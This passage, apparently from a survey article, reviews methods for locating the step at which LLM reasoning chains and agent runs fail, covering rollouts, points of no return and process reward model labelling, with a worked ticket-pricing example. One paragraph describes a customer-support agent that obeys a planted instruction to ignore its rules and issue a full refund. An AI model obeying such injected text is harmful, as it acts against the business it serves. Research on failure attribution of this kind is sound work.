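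Their results show how much the control matters. They chose 62 failures that the agents made repeatedly and rarely escaped when restarted at their first irreversible action, with that action unchanged. But when they restarted these runs at random steps, again with the original action, the agents succeeded 27.7% of the time. The chance of recovery also varies with the step. At the steps chosen by Grok 4.7, the highest-scoring of 13 models, 55.8% of corrected continuations succeeded, and the placebo accounted for only about 4.5 points of that.

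The same control clarifies the last column of the ticket table. When the model regenerates the later steps after the same wrong discount in step 2, the check still corrects the answer with probability 0.25. Correcting the discount therefore adds 0.375 to the probability of success. For step 3, the probability is 0.25 with or without the correction, so the correction adds nothing. A researcher who corrected the fee in step 3, ran the model once and saw the right answer would be wrong to call that step decisive, because the later check fixed the answer.

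Automated methods generally rescue far fewer runs than the *TrajAudit* annotators did. With up to five rounds of attempts, Zhu and colleagues repaired 64.6% of failed solutions on a set of competition mathematics problems, but only 23.0% on a set of short programming tasks. Since they used only questions that the model had already answered correctly at least once, some of these repairs may have been lucky reruns. *DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) edits an agent's plan or instructions at a suspected step and runs it again from there, which rescued between 18% and 28% of failed attempts at web and general research tasks. The remaining failures may still have had a decisive step. The method may have picked the wrong step or written a poor correction, or the agent may have made a new mistake afterwards.

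With agents, even leaving the earlier steps unchanged can be hard. Copying the text is enough for a chain of thought, but an agent's earlier actions may have altered files or sent messages, and editing the log does not undo them. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested how well a saved state reproduces the original run, using a fixed program in place of a model so that any difference had to come from the restoration. When tools failed at random 20% of the time, the restored runs differed from the original in 20 of 24 cases, although the saved states were identical and the restored runs agreed with one another. The saved state did not include the position in the random-number sequence that determined when a tool would fail. Restoring that position removed every difference.

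None of those departures changed the final grade, so it is unclear how often such flaws would alter a verdict about a decisive step. Still, a researcher who only checks that restored runs agree with each other could miss the problem. Canale and Soulis repeat every recorded action before the chosen step and confirm that they get exactly the same observations. This works because their simulated environment has no randomness, which is rarely true of the systems that agents work with outside a laboratory.

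### Is the earliest decisive step the one to blame?

*SearchAuditor* (2026) gives the best defence of the earliest-step convention in its instructions to the model that judges failed searches. Almost any failed run could have been rescued later, so the possibility of a later rescue does not rule out an earlier mistake as the decisive one. The judge should look for the point "where the wrong path was set", even if the agent later missed a chance to repair the mistake. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) similarly instructs its judge to choose the earlier step if a later step only repeats, spreads or amplifies the earlier mistake.

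An example from Deng and colleagues shows the convention working well. A team of agents had to count the films that two rankings shared. One agent retrieved a table with *Demon Slayer* in tenth place. At step 16, another agent left it out of the top ten and included the eleventh-place film instead. The count at step 19 was therefore five shared films instead of six. Correcting that count would have saved the answer, but the error came from step 16, so step 16 better explains the failure.

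The convention also keeps evaluators from putting all the blame on missed checks. A check that could have caught a mistake is nearly always decisive, because a working check would have saved the answer. If evaluators chose the latest decisive step, they would often name the last missed check and learn little about where the mistake came from. In the ticket chain, they would name step 4 under every continuation rule in the table.

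This defence holds only if the later mistakes are consequences of the earlier one, as they are in the film example. Zhu and colleagues define later repairable steps as consequences, but whether they are in fact depends on whether the later mistake would have been just as likely without the earlier one. In the ticket chain it would have been, so step 3 is not a consequence of step 2, and "where the wrong path was set" describes both steps. The independent second faults that Wang, Wen and colleagues recorded raise the same problem in real runs.

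The difficulty is clearer when agents start over. Ma and colleagues describe a run with four attempts at one task, each with a new plan. In the first attempt, the agents tried to find a web page by scrolling, and in the second they used a calendar. Each strategy could go wrong in different ways. A correction in the first attempt might have made the others unnecessary, so the convention favours it. But the first attempt's failure explains only why the agents tried again, not why the second attempt failed. Ma and colleagues found several attempts in 9 of the 14 Who&When runs whose labels they considered uncertain. They conclude that blaming one step is often ill-posed, because different corrections can each repair the same run.

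When the error is an omission, the convention places the label earlier in the run than is justified. In 17 of the failures that Canale and Soulis studied, the agent never opened an attachment with information it needed. It could have done so at any step between learning that the attachment existed and taking the action that depended on it, and any of these steps might have saved the run. The convention would choose the first one, even if waiting a little longer would have done no harm. *TRAJDEBUG* partly guards against this by telling the judge that the first few steps of exploration are often normal.

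The earliest correction is not always the most reliable either. In a 44-step run from the same study, the agent had to compensate a customer for late deliveries. The automatic check found only one fault, a missing or incomplete email. Seven of the 13 models proposed a new email at step 43 that led to success in all five continuations, compared with one in five for the original action. Two others told the agent to look up an order at step 34, which led to success in three of five continuations, compared with none for the original action. If three successes are enough to make a step decisive, the convention selects step 34, the earlier of the two. Five continuations are too few to measure the difference well, but an early correction is plausibly less reliable because it leaves the agent more steps in which to go wrong.

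Canale and Soulis accept both kinds of repair as valid. In their example, an agent doesn't read the policy at step 5 and issues the wrong refund at step 40. Either making it read the policy or correcting the refund could save the run, but only one of these repairs would match a root-cause label. They add that their score measures how a failure can be repaired, and that explaining why it happened would need separate labels.

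A defender of the convention could narrow it to the earliest decisive mistake among those that led to one another. This gives the right answer for the film count and seems to be what most of the convention's supporters mean. But it gives two answers for the ticket chain if the later steps are ideal, one for the discount and one for the fee. It also requires the evaluator to trace which mistakes produced which. The Who&When formula involves neither multiple answers nor this tracing. When several steps qualify, Deng and colleagues have their judge compare how directly each one explains the failure, even though their definition specifies the earliest.

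*Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) drops both the single label and the test behind it. It looks for every step that contains an error, is not corrected later and contributes to the failure, even if correcting that step alone would not have saved the run. In the ticket chain, this set includes both the discount and the fee, which seems a fairer description of what went wrong than either step alone. But a researcher can no longer test a label by changing one step and running the agent again, because a step can be labeled correctly even if fixing it would not bring success.

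## The step after which failure could no longer be avoided

Evaluators look for a decisive step by imagining a correction to the run. They can also leave the run as it is and look for the point of no return, the earliest step after which no available continuation reaches a correct result.

### A definition that covers every continuation

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, used this idea to label TraceElephant, a dataset of 220 failed runs from three agent systems. They write T_≤t for a run up to and including step t, and C(T_≤t) for all the valid ways it could continue. The outcome Ω is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and ⊕ joins a continuation to the steps already taken. The failure step is

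t* = min { t : Ω(T_≤t ⊕ T′) = 0 for every T′ in C(T_≤t) }

Every failed run has exactly one point of no return, the first step after which every possible continuation fails. If all continuations from step 5 fail, then all continuations from step 6 fail too, because they are among the continuations from step 5. If no earlier step qualifies, the last one does, because the run has ended in failure. *Harnesses for Inference-Time Alignment over Execution Trajectories* (2026) calls a prefix recoverable if at least one continuation from it succeeds, so in its terms the point of no return is the first step that leaves the run unrecoverable.

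In the ticket chain, the model can still reach 186 after getting both the discount and the fee wrong, because it may find the mistakes when it checks its work. It loses that chance when it approves the total in step 4. Failure therefore becomes unavoidable at step 4, although the first false step is step 2.

### A causal finding or a judgement about duty?

Chen and colleagues add that when a later agent has the explicit job of catching an earlier agent's mistake, they attribute the failure to the step where the later agent misses it. In their example, an agent invents a fact at step t, and a verifier that should detect such errors misses it at step t + 2. They attribute the failure to the verifier because the system could still have recovered until then.

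They present this as part of the same definition, but their formula doesn't include roles, and the two can disagree. Suppose the ticket model's check never finds anything. After the wrong discount in step 2, no continuation reaches 186, so the formula selects step 2. The check was supposed to catch the mistake and didn't, so the rule about roles selects step 4. The formula alone would attribute the failure to a verifier that misses a mistake if it catches a quarter of all mistakes, but not if it never catches any.

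Suppose instead that nobody asked the model to check its work, but it happens to notice its mistakes 25% of the time. The formula then picks the step where the model failed to notice its mistake, even though it had no duty to check there.

The rule about roles is therefore a judgement about duty. It matches a causal finding only when the verifier had a real chance of catching the mistake. A defender could include the duties in the formula by counting a continuation as feasible if every agent in it does its assigned job. The run would then count as recoverable until step 4 because of the useless check, and the disagreement would disappear. But "feasible" would now describe what the system was supposed to do, which nobody could discover by rerunning the actual system.

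Judging whether a verifier failed in its duty also requires knowing what it was asked to do and what information it had. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) distinguishes a check that crashed or timed out from one that ran properly but could not have detected the defect. It warns against repairing a component that behaved correctly given its inputs and obligations. If the instruction for step 4 was only to check the arithmetic, approving "190 + 30 = 220" was correct. TraceElephant suits such questions because it records each agent's instructions and exact input, which Who&When does not.

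Three annotators labelled the steps by reading the runs and discussing the cases they were unsure about, but they did not test whether other continuations would also have failed. In two of the three systems, most of the labelled steps come early, which Chen and colleagues connect with the initial planning. An early plan can make failure unavoidable, but annotators would have produced the same pattern if they had simply looked for where the trouble began.

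One of the diagnosis methods that Chen and colleagues evaluate involves changing the input to a suspected step, running the system again, and examining the next three steps. They limit the test to three steps because even a good correction may not lead to success over a long run, and because chance has more influence the longer the run continues. The method can therefore show that an agent's behaviour improves after a change, but not that failure was inevitable without it.

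### Generating one step again

Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, tests for recoverability by experiment. Shah treats a run as a structural causal model, in which each variable depends on earlier variables and on chance. A researcher can change one variable, let everything after it follow, and see how the outcome changes. The variables are the state from which the agent decides (its instructions and all messages so far), the action it takes, the result it gets back and the final outcome. The basic test of a step k has five parts:

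1. Keep the recorded actions before step k.
2. Have the same model choose its action at step k again, from the same state.
3. Let the agent continue to the end and choose every later action afresh.
4. Repeat this many times and count the failures.
5. Compare the failure rate with the original outcome, and calculate a confidence interval for the difference.

Nobody supplies a correction, so the test avoids the problem of how much a correction may contain. The model just gets another try.

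Shah's main example is a customer-support agent that receives a message with a planted instruction to ignore its rules and issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a polite confirmation. The refund call did the damage, but Shah regards it as the mechanical consequence of the decision one step earlier, which the method identifies as the cause.

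The third part of the test creates a problem. When the model generates an early, irrelevant step again, it also gets another try at the later step that mattered, so the irrelevant step appears to have an effect. The ticket chain shows how misleading this can be:

| Generated again from | Steps kept | Chance of a correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | None | 55% |
| Step 2, the discount | 1 | 55% |
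| Step 3, the fee | 1 and 2 | 25% |
| Step 4, the check | 1 to 3 | 25% |
| Step 5, the answer | 1 to 4 | 0% |

The 55% is the model's ordinary success rate. When the chain is regenerated from step 3 or step 4, only the check can still help. Step 1 is true and the model always gets it right, but regenerating the chain from there raises the chance of success from zero to 55%, more than twice the figure for step 4. A researcher who looked for the largest effect could therefore blame a correct step.

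Shah's remedy is to choose the latest step whose effect is distinguishable from zero, which is the last point where a new decision could still make the run succeed. In the ticket chain this is step 4. If the probabilities were known exactly, this rule and Chen and colleagues' formula would always pick out the same step, because the last step from which a new attempt can succeed is also the first step after which none can.

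To test the rule, Shah built an artificial causal model with three steps, in which the middle step decided the outcome. The method identified the middle step, and regenerating the third step had no significant effect. This confirms that the first step's misleading effect doesn't change the rule's result. But the model has only one cause and no later check that could have caught the mistake, so it doesn't test the rule where it is most open to dispute. A second artificial model tests a different method, for faults that cause a failure only together. Pakhomov and Nijkamp point out that Shah's only validation was on these two artificial models. They add that Shah recommends reporting how often a replayed agent repeats its recorded actions but gives no such figure.

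Like choosing the latest decisive step, this rule tends to select the missed check. Every failed run of the ticket model contains a mistake that the check could have caught, so the rule selects step 4 every time. That label has some value, because a perfect check would prevent every failure, whereas reading the fee correctly every time would raise the success rate only from 55% to 85%.

The last step at which failure could still be avoided may also be a poor place to restart. The ticket model succeeds 55% of the time when it restarts at step 2, but only 25% of the time when it restarts at step 4. Canale and Soulis also found that late repairs did worse in their simulated back office. When they forced a strong diagnosing model to make its one correction at the last step, its score fell by 17.1 percentage points.

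### Almost nothing is strictly inevitable

A language model samples its words at random, so until it gives its answer, it could almost always still write "Wait, 10% of 200 is 20" and start again. If the definition is taken literally, the point of no return would therefore be the final step of nearly every failed chain of thought. In the ticket chain it is step 4 only because the model never corrects a total in step 5. If the model did so one time in a thousand, the point of no return would be step 5.

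Strict inevitability makes more sense for agents, because they can take actions that they cannot undo. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) looked for steps that made failure inevitable in failed runs by agents serving simulated airline and retail customers. After each step, they checked whether the correct actions could still bring the database to the required final state. This check needs no sampling, because the database always responds to the same actions in the same way.

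Only 66 of 596 failures (11.1%) contained a step that made the goal impossible to reach. In the others, the agent stopped while success was still possible, so the point of no return would be that last step. With the same agent, the proportion was 36.4% for airline tasks and 2.3% for retail tasks. With a different agent on telecom tasks, it was 87.4%.

Whether a run became unrecoverable also depended on how recovery was defined. Naagarajan and Streif took 198 failed runs by a coding agent and tried applying the known repair after each step. 7.6% of the runs became unrecoverable at some point if recovery required the repaired program to pass its tests, compared with 52.4% if it required only that the repair could still be applied to the files the agent had changed.

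### Choosing a threshold

For most runs, researchers have to replace "no continuation succeeds" with "few continuations succeed". *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) calls a failure locally recoverable if at least one of several new continuations reaches the right answer. The verdict then depends on the number of attempts, as it does for the decisive step. With eight attempts from step 4 of the ticket chain, there is a 10% chance that all fail and the researcher wrongly declares the run lost before the check. Shah's rule also depends on the number of attempts, because more attempts let researchers distinguish smaller chances of rescue from zero, which moves the verdict to a later step.

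Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, handle this more carefully. They restarted a coding agent from many points in 47 failed attempts to fix real software bugs, and ran 15,576 continuations in total. They write h_s for the run up to step s and U(h_s) for the upper end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval on its chance of success. The point of no return is

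t_pnr = min { t : U(h_s) ≤ 0.15 for every s ≥ t }

A candidate step was tested by running 24 continuations from it. If all 24 fail, the upper confidence limit on the probability of success is about 0.10, but a single success raises it above 0.15. The resulting label has a known error rate, unlike one based on a reader's judgement or a single rescued run.

The definition includes the condition "for every s ≥ t" because a low chance of success can rise again. It therefore loses an advantage of the strict definition, under which whether a run has passed its point of no return by a given step depends only on the steps up to then. Imagine two runs with the same first ten steps, after which the chance of success is 10%. In one, the chance never rises. In the other, a lucky discovery raises it to 40%, but the run still fails. The first run has passed its point of no return by step 10, but the second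 hasn't.

The threshold of 0.15 also needs a justification, because a modest change to it can move the blame to a different step. If the true probabilities are known, a threshold of 0.15 gives step 4 in the ticket chain, the missed check. A threshold of 0.30 gives step 2, the first mistake, because the wrong discount has already reduced the chance of success to 25%.

Shen and colleagues consider the point of no return more robust than a single decisive step, because they certify that the chance of success is low instead of locating its largest drop. This protects the label against sampling noise, but the label still depends on the choice of threshold. In 30 of their 47 runs, the chance of success fell gradually over many steps, and in such runs a different threshold will often select a different step.

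A threshold is easier to defend when the aim is to decide when to abandon a run. Shen and colleagues estimate that restarting from scratch at the point of no return would raise the success rate on the affected tasks from 44% to 53%, if the system never restarted a run that would have succeeded. When deciding whether to restart, it doesn't matter whether that step contains a mistake. The point of no return came a median of six steps after the largest fall in the chance of success, so a developer looking for where the failure began would usually have to search further back.

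### A stronger model could recover later

Chains of thought from a single model under fixed conditions do show something like a point of no return. *Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026) took failed solutions to problems from AIME 2026, a mathematics competition, and had the same model continue each one 16 times from each of ten points. In the examples shown, the success rate is high at the early points, then drops sharply and stays low. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) reports that when a solution is already flawed, regenerating the rest usually continues the same faulty reasoning.

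Another model might recover from the same faulty reasoning. In *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026), researchers trained models to continue from flawed beginnings, which made them better at recovering from early mistakes. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) finds that models trained for extended reasoning often recover after a detected failure, though the recovery rate varies sharply between tasks. Among cases with a failure, those with self-correction had a recovery rate 39 percentage points higher than those without.

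The step after which failure is unavoidable can therefore differ between models, even for the same five lines about tickets. It is step 2 for a model that never finds its mistakes, step 4 for one that sometimes finds them in its check, and step 5 for one that might still correct the total as it reports it. As models get better at recovering, the label moves towards the end of the chain, even if the original mistakes occur at the same steps.

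Whether failure can still be avoided also depends on how much computation the model is allowed. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, gave two small models a set of mathematics problems with different limits on solution length. As the limit rose from 1,024 to 8,192 tokens, the share of problems that one model could solve from scratch rose from 0% to 79%, while the other model's share stayed at 10–12%. For some models, then, a prefix that looks hopeless under a tight limit may only need more tokens. Bulut also retested 148 cases in which one to three of four attempts had succeeded. After eight attempts, 55 of them still had between three and five successes, so many states are neither clearly lost nor clearly safe.

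Shen and colleagues gave each continuation only the steps left from an original limit of 100, and 31% of continuations ended because they ran out. A weaker agent ran out in 58% of its continuations. When they restored the weaker agent's full limit in ten runs, the largest drop in its chance of success came later in all ten. Some of the apparent effect of a bad step was therefore due to having too few steps left to recover from it.

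The purpose of the label determines whose recovery should count. A developer repairing one agent needs to know when that agent could no longer succeed, whereas a supervisor who can hand the task to a stronger model can step in later. Shah's tool can replace the model from a chosen step onward, which could measure the difference, but neither of the two published tests uses this feature.

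## Scoring steps by the change in the chance of success

When the chance of success falls gradually over a run, any threshold for the point of no return is somewhat arbitrary. An alternative is to score every step by how much it raised or lowered that chance. Researchers developed this idea mainly for training models, where they have to divide credit or blame for a result among the steps that led to it. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky described this credit assignment problem as "how to distribute the credit of success among the multitude of ..." (quoted in *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025).

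In reinforcement learning, a model generates answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. If the reward depends only on the final answer, simple methods penalize every token of a failed chain equally. Zhang (2026) points out in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of credit assignment for language models, that a wrong tool call at turn 3 of an agent's run then receives the same penalty as each of the dozens of correct actions after it.

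A process reward model gives more detailed feedback by scoring each step. Developers use the scores as rewards during training, to choose among finished solutions, or to decide which unfinished solution to extend. But the reward model has to learn from labelled steps, and human labels like those in PRM800K are expensive. Most of the cheaper labels come from estimates of the chance of success.

### The value of a prefix

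The value of a prefix is the probability that a given model reaches the correct answer from that part of the chain. If V_t is the value after step t, and V_0 is the value of the question alone, the credit for step t is

c_t = V_t − V_(t−1)

Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, argue that a step's reward should measure this change, which they call progress, instead of the value. A mediocre step from a promising position can have a higher value than an excellent step from a poor one. In their example, a search that ranks steps by value keeps a step that lowered the chance of success by 0.05 and drops one that raised it by 0.20.

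The ticket chain has these values and credits:

| Point in the chain | Value | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 0.55 | |
| After step 1, the correct subtotal | 0.55 | 0 |
| After step 2, the wrong discount | 0.25 | −0.30 |
| After step 3, the wrong fee | 0.25 | 0 |
| After step 4, the missed check | 0 | −0.25 |
| After step 5, the answer | 0 | 0 |

Step 3 is false and accounts for most of the overcharge, but it gets no blame because by then only the check could correct the answer. The missed check gets nearly as much blame as the wrong discount.

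The zero for step 3 correctly describes the change in probability, but it depends on the order of the steps. If the discount had been right, misreading the fee would have lowered the value from 0.625 to 0.25. If the model had dealt with the fee before the discount, this method would have assigned the whole 0.30 to the fee and nothing to the discount. When two mistakes would each spoil the answer, the method assigns the blame to whichever comes first, whereas a Shapley value would average over both orders.

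The credits in any chain add up to the final outcome minus the starting value, here 0 − 0.55. The net blame in a failed chain therefore equals the model's initial chance of success. If a model has a 2% chance of solving an olympiad problem, a failed chain has only 0.02 of net blame, however bad the reasoning, so credits from easy and hard problems are not directly comparable.

Credit also depends on what one compares the step with. The value before step 2 averages over everything the model might write there, including the wrong discount it produces 20% of the time. Compared with a correct discount, the wrong one costs 0.375 instead of 0.30. Zhang gives a general formula that makes the choice explicit. For an actual step a and a reference step a′, credit is the expected difference in the final reward R:

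Δ = E[R(run with a) − R(run with a′)]

Both runs, one with the step being scored and one with a reference step in its place, start from the same state and continue under the same rules. Changing the reference step, the model that continues the run, the length limit or the grader changes the quantity being measured. If a researcher restores the same state and runs both versions many times, the average difference in success is an unbiased estimate of the chosen quantity.

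A log alone may not even show whether a step helped or hurt. In Zhang's proof, a hidden coin determines which of two actions an agent takes, and every recorded run succeeds. Either action could still be better on average, because the records don't show what the other action would have done in the same hidden state.

### Labelling steps with rollouts

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, turned the idea into a way of labelling steps without human annotators. They defined the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer. To measure it, they had a completing model generate N rollouts from the step and compared the answers with the known one. They considered two labels:

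hard label = 1 if at least one rollout reaches the correct answer, and 0 otherwise

soft label = (number of rollouts that reach the correct answer) / N

The soft label estimates the value of the prefix. The hard label indicates only whether success is still possible, so it is close to a test for the point of no return.

Step 2 of the ticket chain is false. With eight rollouts from that step, its soft label averages 0.25, but its hard label is 1 with probability 1 − 0.75⁸, or about 90%. The hard label for step 3 is 1 equally often, and the hard label for step 4 is always 0. A researcher who labels every step and looks for the first 0 will therefore find it at step 4 about 81% of the time, at step 2 about 10% and at step 3 about 9%.

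More rollouts make the hard label worse at detecting the false step. With 16, step 2 is labeled correct about 99% of the time. *Math-Shepherd* reports a similar effect in a comparison with 160 hand-marked steps from grade-school problems. The hard labels' accuracy reached 86% with four rollouts and then declined, apparently because extra attempts gave more chances to reach the right answer despite a wrong step. The soft labels kept getting closer to the human ones. The team nonetheless trained on hard labels, which were easier to use with standard software, and found little difference between the reward models trained on each kind.

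The soft label estimates value without this bias, but it is imprecise when there are few rollouts. With eight rollouts before step 2 and eight after it, the estimated drop of 0.30 has a standard error of about 0.23. Reducing that error to 0.05 would take about 174 rollouts at each point. Labelling takes a lot of computing even with few rollouts. Yang and colleagues used about 23,000 hours on A100 graphics processors to label roughly a million steps with eight rollouts each.

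A binary search can reduce the number of rollouts needed to find the error. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision*, test a failed solution by running rollouts from its midpoint. If any rollout succeeds, they take the first half to be correct and search the second half; otherwise they search the first half. They repeat this until one step remains. For a solution with M steps and k rollouts per test, the number of rollouts grows with k log M instead of kM, so a 100-step solution needs about seven tests instead of 100. They collected over 1.5 million labels with a method built around this search.

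The search assumes that no rollout succeeds from a prefix containing an error and that at least one succeeds from any prefix without an error. In the ticket chain the first assumption is false, and the result depends on where the search starts. If it first tests the prefix ending at step 3, it returns step 4 about 90% of the time and step 2, the first false step, about 1% of the time. If it first tests the prefix ending at step 2, it returns step 2 about 10% of the time.

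In *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model*, Sun, Du and colleagues (2025) start testing at an earlier step when the completing model rarely solves the problem, because they found that first errors tend to come earlier in such problems. Together with a variable number of rollouts, this cut the computation by 64% compared with testing the steps in order.

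### A different model moves the blame

Suppose the check in step 4 caught and repaired errors 90% of the time instead of 25%. The chance of success would be 0.94 after step 1, 0.90 after steps 2 and 3, and 0 after step 4. The wrong discount would lower it by only 0.04, and the missed check would lower it by 0.90. Step 4 would replace step 2 as the main error, although the text of the chain is the same.

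The hard label has a similar effect without any change of model. Setlur and colleagues note that a solver with success rate p that makes K attempts and can recognise a right answer succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K. This is also the probability that at least one of K rollouts succeeds. A hard label from eight rollouts therefore measures the chance of success of a much stronger solver than the completing model. For the ticket chain, that solver's chance of success drops by about 0.10, 0 and 0.90.

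If the completing model is strong enough, nearly all the credits are close to zero. Setlur and colleagues point out that when a model can succeed from any prefix, its chance of success barely changes from step to step, so the credits don't distinguish good steps from bad ones. A very weak model has the same problem because it fails from every prefix. Credits are informative only for problems that the completing model solves some of the time but not always.

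Yang and colleagues measured how much the labels depend on the choice of model. They trained a Qwen model and a Llama model of similar size on the same examples, then had each produce hard labels for 1,000 solutions. The two models gave the same label to only 79% of steps, and they agreed less often on solutions with more steps. Chance accounts for some of the disagreement, since two sets of rollouts from the same model would also differ.

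Rollouts, however, misplace the first error in a pattern. In *SCAN*, Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025) used four completing models to locate the first errors in *ProcessBench* and compared the results with the human labels. Rollouts placed the error too early mainly in problems that the completing model rarely solved, where it could fail even from a correct prefix. They placed it too late when the model corrected the mistake. For the more capable Qwen model, these late labels came mostly from problems it usually solved.

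Sun and colleagues found that errors come sooner in harder problems. If they also used rollouts to locate those errors, part of this pattern could come from early labels caused by the completing model's weakness, rather than from earlier errors in the solutions.

Both teams try to correct for the model's ability by dividing the value of a prefix by the model's chance of solving the problem from scratch. Ding and colleagues cap this ratio at 1 and use it as a soft label for steps shortly before the apparent error. Sun and colleagues label a step wrong if the ratio after it is 0.5 or less. In the original ticket example, the ratio after step 2 is 0.25/0.55, or about 0.45, so the 0.5 threshold correctly marks the wrong discount as the first false step.

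With the better check, the ratio is 0.90/0.94, or about 0.96, and the same false discount passes. Dividing by the overall success rate may work when one model is worse than another at everything, but it doesn't help when a model is especially good at finding mistakes, because that ability raises the value after a false step much more than the value of the question alone. Ding and colleagues want corrected scores to be consistent across models, but the scores in this example would not be.

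### How well rollout labels match human labels

*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared hard labels from seven completing models with the human labels in PRM800K's test set. Each model's labels matched the human labels on only 61% to 67% of steps. The larger models did no better. A general model with 32 billion parameters reached 63%, while a mathematics model with 1.5 billion reached 66%. Agreement was far below the 86% in *Math-Shepherd*, perhaps partly because that comparison used easier problems.

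Xie and colleagues argue that a step's correctness depends on the reasoning and shouldn't depend on which model continues it. This is a good objection to using rollouts to find the first false step, but not to the value of a prefix, which is supposed to depend on the model. A label that marks the wrong ticket discount as correct is inaccurate about the arithmetic, but it accurately shows that the model can still reach 186.

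To bring the labels closer to correctness, the team had a judge model read each successful rollout and count it as a failure if it explicitly corrected the step being scored. In the ticket chain, every successful rollout after step 2 depends on such a correction, so the wrong discount would get a 0. Agreement with the human labels rose to between 67% and 71%. Much of the disagreement remained. Some of it probably came from correct steps after which the completing model made new mistakes, and checking successful rollouts for corrections can't fix those labels.

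Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) at Alibaba's Qwen team compared reward models trained on each kind of label in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*. They labeled the same 860,000 solutions twice, once with rollouts and once with a model judge, and trained a reward model on each set of labels. They trained a third on a smaller set from PRM800K. They tested all three on *ProcessBench* and on choosing the best of eight solutions to a problem, where only the final answer counts.

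| Source of training labels | Training solutions | *ProcessBench* score | Correct answers when choosing from eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Model judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| Humans | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

The order is reversed in the last column, but the differences there are small. Choosing the most common answer did better than all three, at 66.2%. On *ProcessBench*, human labels clearly produced the best detector of first errors, with less than a third of the data. Their advantage was largest on the hardest problems, while the rollout labels did best on grade-school problems.

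Zhang and colleagues also tested reward models on solutions with a false step and a correct final answer. A model trained on the *Math-Shepherd* labels located the error in 3.8% of them, compared with 38.2% for one trained from the same base model on human labels. One would expect this gap if rollouts often recover from such errors, because the hard label then trains the reward model to accept the false step.

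The team's explanation is that a process reward model should judge whether the current step is correct, while a value model predicts whether the solution will succeed. Rollouts supply training data for predicting success. The best way to score a whole solution also depends on the training labels. For reward models trained on rollout labels, the last step's score worked better than the lowest score or the product of all the scores, presumably because it already reflects the whole solution. For those trained on human or judge labels, the lowest score and the product worked better.

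To remove unreliable labels, Zhang and colleagues kept only the roughly 40% of solutions for which rollouts and the judge agreed about where the error was. A reward model trained on this smaller set performed as well as one trained on all the judge's labels. Filtering by agreement can therefore produce good training data, but it excludes more than half the solutions, including those where it is hardest to tell which step was at fault.

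Two studies appear to conflict on whether stricter thresholds help. When Zhang and colleagues required more of the eight rollouts to succeed before calling a step correct, their reward models got worse. Sun and colleagues found that requiring a ratio above 0.5 matched human labels better than accepting any success. The results probably differ because Sun and colleagues' threshold is relative to the model's chance of solving the whole problem. A fixed requirement of four successes in eight would reject most correct steps in a problem that the model solves 10% of the time.

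### Blaming the weakest step

Jia and colleagues distinguish three ways to assign credit to steps based on the final answer. Uniform assignment gives every step an equal share. Causal assignment, their name for the rollout method, scores a step by what happens after it. Weakest-link assignment, which they propose, treats a chain as correct only if every step is correct, so it attributes a failure to an incorrect step.

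For the ticket chain, uniform assignment spreads blame over all five steps, including step 1, which is correct. Causal assignment divides the blame between steps 2 and 4, in proportions that depend on the model. Weakest-link assignment, which uses the first flagged prefix as its verdict, picks step 2 however well the model checks its work. This choice is stable because the method uses prefix correctness, which counts an error even if a later step repairs it.

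It is hard to learn which step is wrong from final answers alone. Jia and colleagues train a reward model to give each prefix a probability p_t that it contains an error. They combine these probabilities into one prediction for the chain and compare it with whether the answer was wrong. Taking the largest probability follows the weakest-link principle most directly, but it failed in practice. The last prefix contains the whole solution, so the reward model could predict the outcome from that prefix alone. It learned to give the earlier prefixes uninformative scores and so became an outcome reward model.

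Their solution is a weighted average in which prefixes with higher error probabilities count for more:

p(chain) = Σ w_t p_t, where w_t = exp(p_t/α) / Σ_j exp(p_j/α)

The constant α controls how much extra weight the worst prefixes get. As α approaches 0, the formula approaches the largest probability, and as α grows, it approaches an ordinary average. Suppose the reward model gives the first ticket prefix an error probability of 0.1 and each of the other four 0.9. An ordinary average gives the first prefix 20% of the weight. With α = 1 it gets about 10%, and with α = 0.2 about 0.5%. The other four always share the rest equally, so step 2 stands out only because the error probability first rises there, not because of its weight.

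Using only final answers as labels, the method averaged 40.2 on *ProcessBench* with a 7-billion-parameter base model, compared with 38.1 for the best alternative. With a 3-billion-parameter base model, it scored 37.6 against 30.9. It was also slightly better at choosing among finished solutions. But with the larger model, its lead in error detection came from the two easier collections of problems. On the hardest collection, it scored 19.9, while a method that uses neither rollouts nor weakest links scored 25.1.

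One reason may be that wrong steps and wrong answers don't always occur together, as Jia and colleagues acknowledge. In a separate experiment, they used human labels from PRM800K to mark whether each chain contained an error. The weakest-link principle then holds by construction, and their method performed nearly as well as a reward model trained on every step label. This suggests that the principle is a reasonable way to find the first false step when the label records whether the chain contains an error. It is less reliable when the label records whether the answer is correct, and people usually want to assign blame because the answer was wrong.

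### Credit that helps training without naming a cause

Rollout labels can improve a model even if they often disagree with humans. *Math-Shepherd* used its rollout labels to train Mistral-7B, raising the model's accuracy on grade-school problems from 77.9% to 84.1%. Training with rewards from an outcome reward model raised it to 81.8%. On competition problems, accuracy rose from 28.6% to 33.0% with the rollout labels and to 31.3% with the outcome reward model.

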